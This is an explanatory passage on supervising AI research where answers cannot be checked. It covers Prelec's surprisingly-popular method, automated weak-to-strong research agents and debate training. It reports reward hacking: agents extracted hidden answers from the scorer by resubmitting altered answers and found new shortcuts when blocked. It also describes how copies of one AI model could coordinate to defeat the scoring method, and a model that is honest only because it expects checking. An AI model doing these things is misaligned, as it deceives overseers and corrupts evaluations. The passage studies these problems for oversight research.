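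The correct answer wins even though most people got it wrong. People who know about Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common, so they expect to be outnumbered, while people who make the mistake don't expect much disagreement. "No" is therefore more common than the group predicted.

The method encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone with an unusual view tends to expect it to be more common than the group predicts, and so expects to score best by reporting it. Prelec proved that, under his assumptions, this holds even for people who believe they are in the minority.

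Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted can also improve on a vote. Across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority, according to MIT News. The researchers could calculate this figure only because they knew the right answers. *Surprising Popularity*, a blog post about the results, points out that people can use the method without ever learning the truth, so they could apply it to almost any topic, including moral questions. This makes the method attractive for supervising AI, but it also means nobody would notice if it stopped working.

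Coordination can defeat the method completely. If everyone in the example agreed to swap "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, each person would get the same score as before, but the wrong answer would be the surprisingly popular one. People in a large survey would struggle to arrange this, but copies of one AI model might manage it without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do.

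Shared mistakes are a problem even when everyone is honest. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on related methods, explains that results like Prelec's assume that separate random events determine each person's beliefs. AI models with the same training may not meet this condition. Suppose 100 AI reviewers read a safety argument with a serious flaw. Because they reason alike, 90 of them miss it and call the argument sound, though the 100 reviewers predicted, on average, that only 80% would. "Sound" scores ln(0.9/0.8), or about +0.12, while "flawed" scores ln(0.1/0.2), or about −0.69, so the ten reviewers who found the flaw do worst. Prelec's method is meant to reveal what people really believe, which helps a supervisor only if some of them have good reasons for their beliefs.

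### Three kinds of research

Developers who want to train models on tasks with ground truth need to know which kinds of tasks have it. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research with a metric | They see whether a number improved | Making a model better at predicting text, or less likely to cheat on tests |
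| Ordinary empirical science | They judge the experiments and interpretations, and test further predictions | Biology, physics and many experiments on AI models |
| Conceptual work | They think about it and argue | Philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and overall strategies for AI safety |

He thinks people have been good at evaluating empirical science, because experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes, and much worse at evaluating conceptual work, where disagreements last. He therefore hopes to automate empirical research first. The automated researchers could then run many experiments on methods such as debate, and people could use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual work.

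None of the three kinds is defined by length. A philosopher can write an argument in an afternoon, while a physics experiment may take years. The kinds also overlap. Experiments contain many small fuzzy choices. Carlsmith accepts that even the case for trusting the first automated researchers would be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different types of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

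### An automated researcher with a score to aim for

AI agents have already done well at research where a metric measures success. In the 2026 Anthropic report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. The strong model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared results and code with each other.

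The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of a student trained on the true labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on the true labels is right 80% of the time, a student trained on the teacher's labels that is right 75% of the time scores 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as the true ones.

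Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they were free to invent new methods.

The agents' success carried over only partly to other tasks and a larger model. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on judging whether answers to maths and coding problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on maths. They also tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, so the method might still work there.

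The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. They also extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing their answer on a single example, submitting again and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Some shortcuts worked on test data that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training data.

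This is weak evidence about research without a score. The agents could submit as many results as they liked, so they were still learning from the score hundreds of hours into the work. Without it, they would have had no way to tell which of their ideas were improvements. People had also made the hardest judgements beforehand by choosing the problem, the data and the measure of success. The agents also made faster progress, and ended with a higher score, when people gave each of them a different direction to explore.

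Wen and colleagues suggest, much as Leike does, that trying many ideas may partly replace research taste. That depends on being able to tell which ideas work, and a hundred varied strategies for AI safety are no easier to grade than one. Wen and colleagues could also test a suspicious method on new data with known answers, but a supervisor without known answers might mistake a shortcut for a discovery.

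The project does show that agents can design tests that need few resources and abandon the ideas that fail them, and these skills should help with most empirical research. Wen and colleagues also argue that a general solution to the weak-to-strong problem would help people train models on work they can't grade. To know that a solution was general, they would need to test it on such work or a good imitation of it.

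### Hiding the answers

Researchers can imitate an uncheckable task by hiding the answer to a checkable one from the supervisor. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes such an experiment with maths problems. An AI judge decided the rewards, and the researchers used the known answers to measure the models' accuracy. The rewards of a single model trained to satisfy the judge kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When the researchers trained models to debate in front of the judge, rewards and accuracy rose together.

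*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI. In tests on code, logic and maths, debate led to better results, but only if the judge was already above a certain level of ability.

Maths and coding problems have much clearer answers than research plans do. For tasks closer to research planning, Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that experts can settle but other people can't, and research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ended. An experiment on transfer could use such projects.

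1. Researchers collect the notes and code from 200 finished projects, up to an important decision in each, and hide everything that came later.
2. They train one copy of a model on tasks with available answers, such as software with good tests and forecasts that have resolved. A second copy doesn't get this training.
3. Both copies have to say, for each project, which of two explanations the next experiment supported, and give their reasons.
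4. People from outside the field decide which answers to accept. Some read a single answer, and others watch a debate.
5. The researchers reveal the results and count how often the models and the judges were right.

If the trained copy is right more often, its skill has carried over to judgements it wasn't trained on. If judges accept more of its answers but no more of them are correct, training has made it more persuasive. The judges couldn't tell these two outcomes apart without the hidden results.

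Every project in the experiment needs a known result, so the experiment can't include questions that nobody ever settled. Settled questions may differ from unsettled ones in the ways that matter most. They were clear enough for an experiment to answer, and people could understand the answer. A model might do well on all 200 projects and still judge badly whether a field is asking the right questions. It might also produce an argument about a future AI system that no human can follow.

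It is also hard to reproduce the expectations a model would have on a real task that nobody can check. If the model recognises that a test uses a finished project, it can infer that somebody knows the answer. It may then be honest only because it expects them to check, a reason it would not have on the real task. Telling it that no answer exists won't help if it doesn't believe this.
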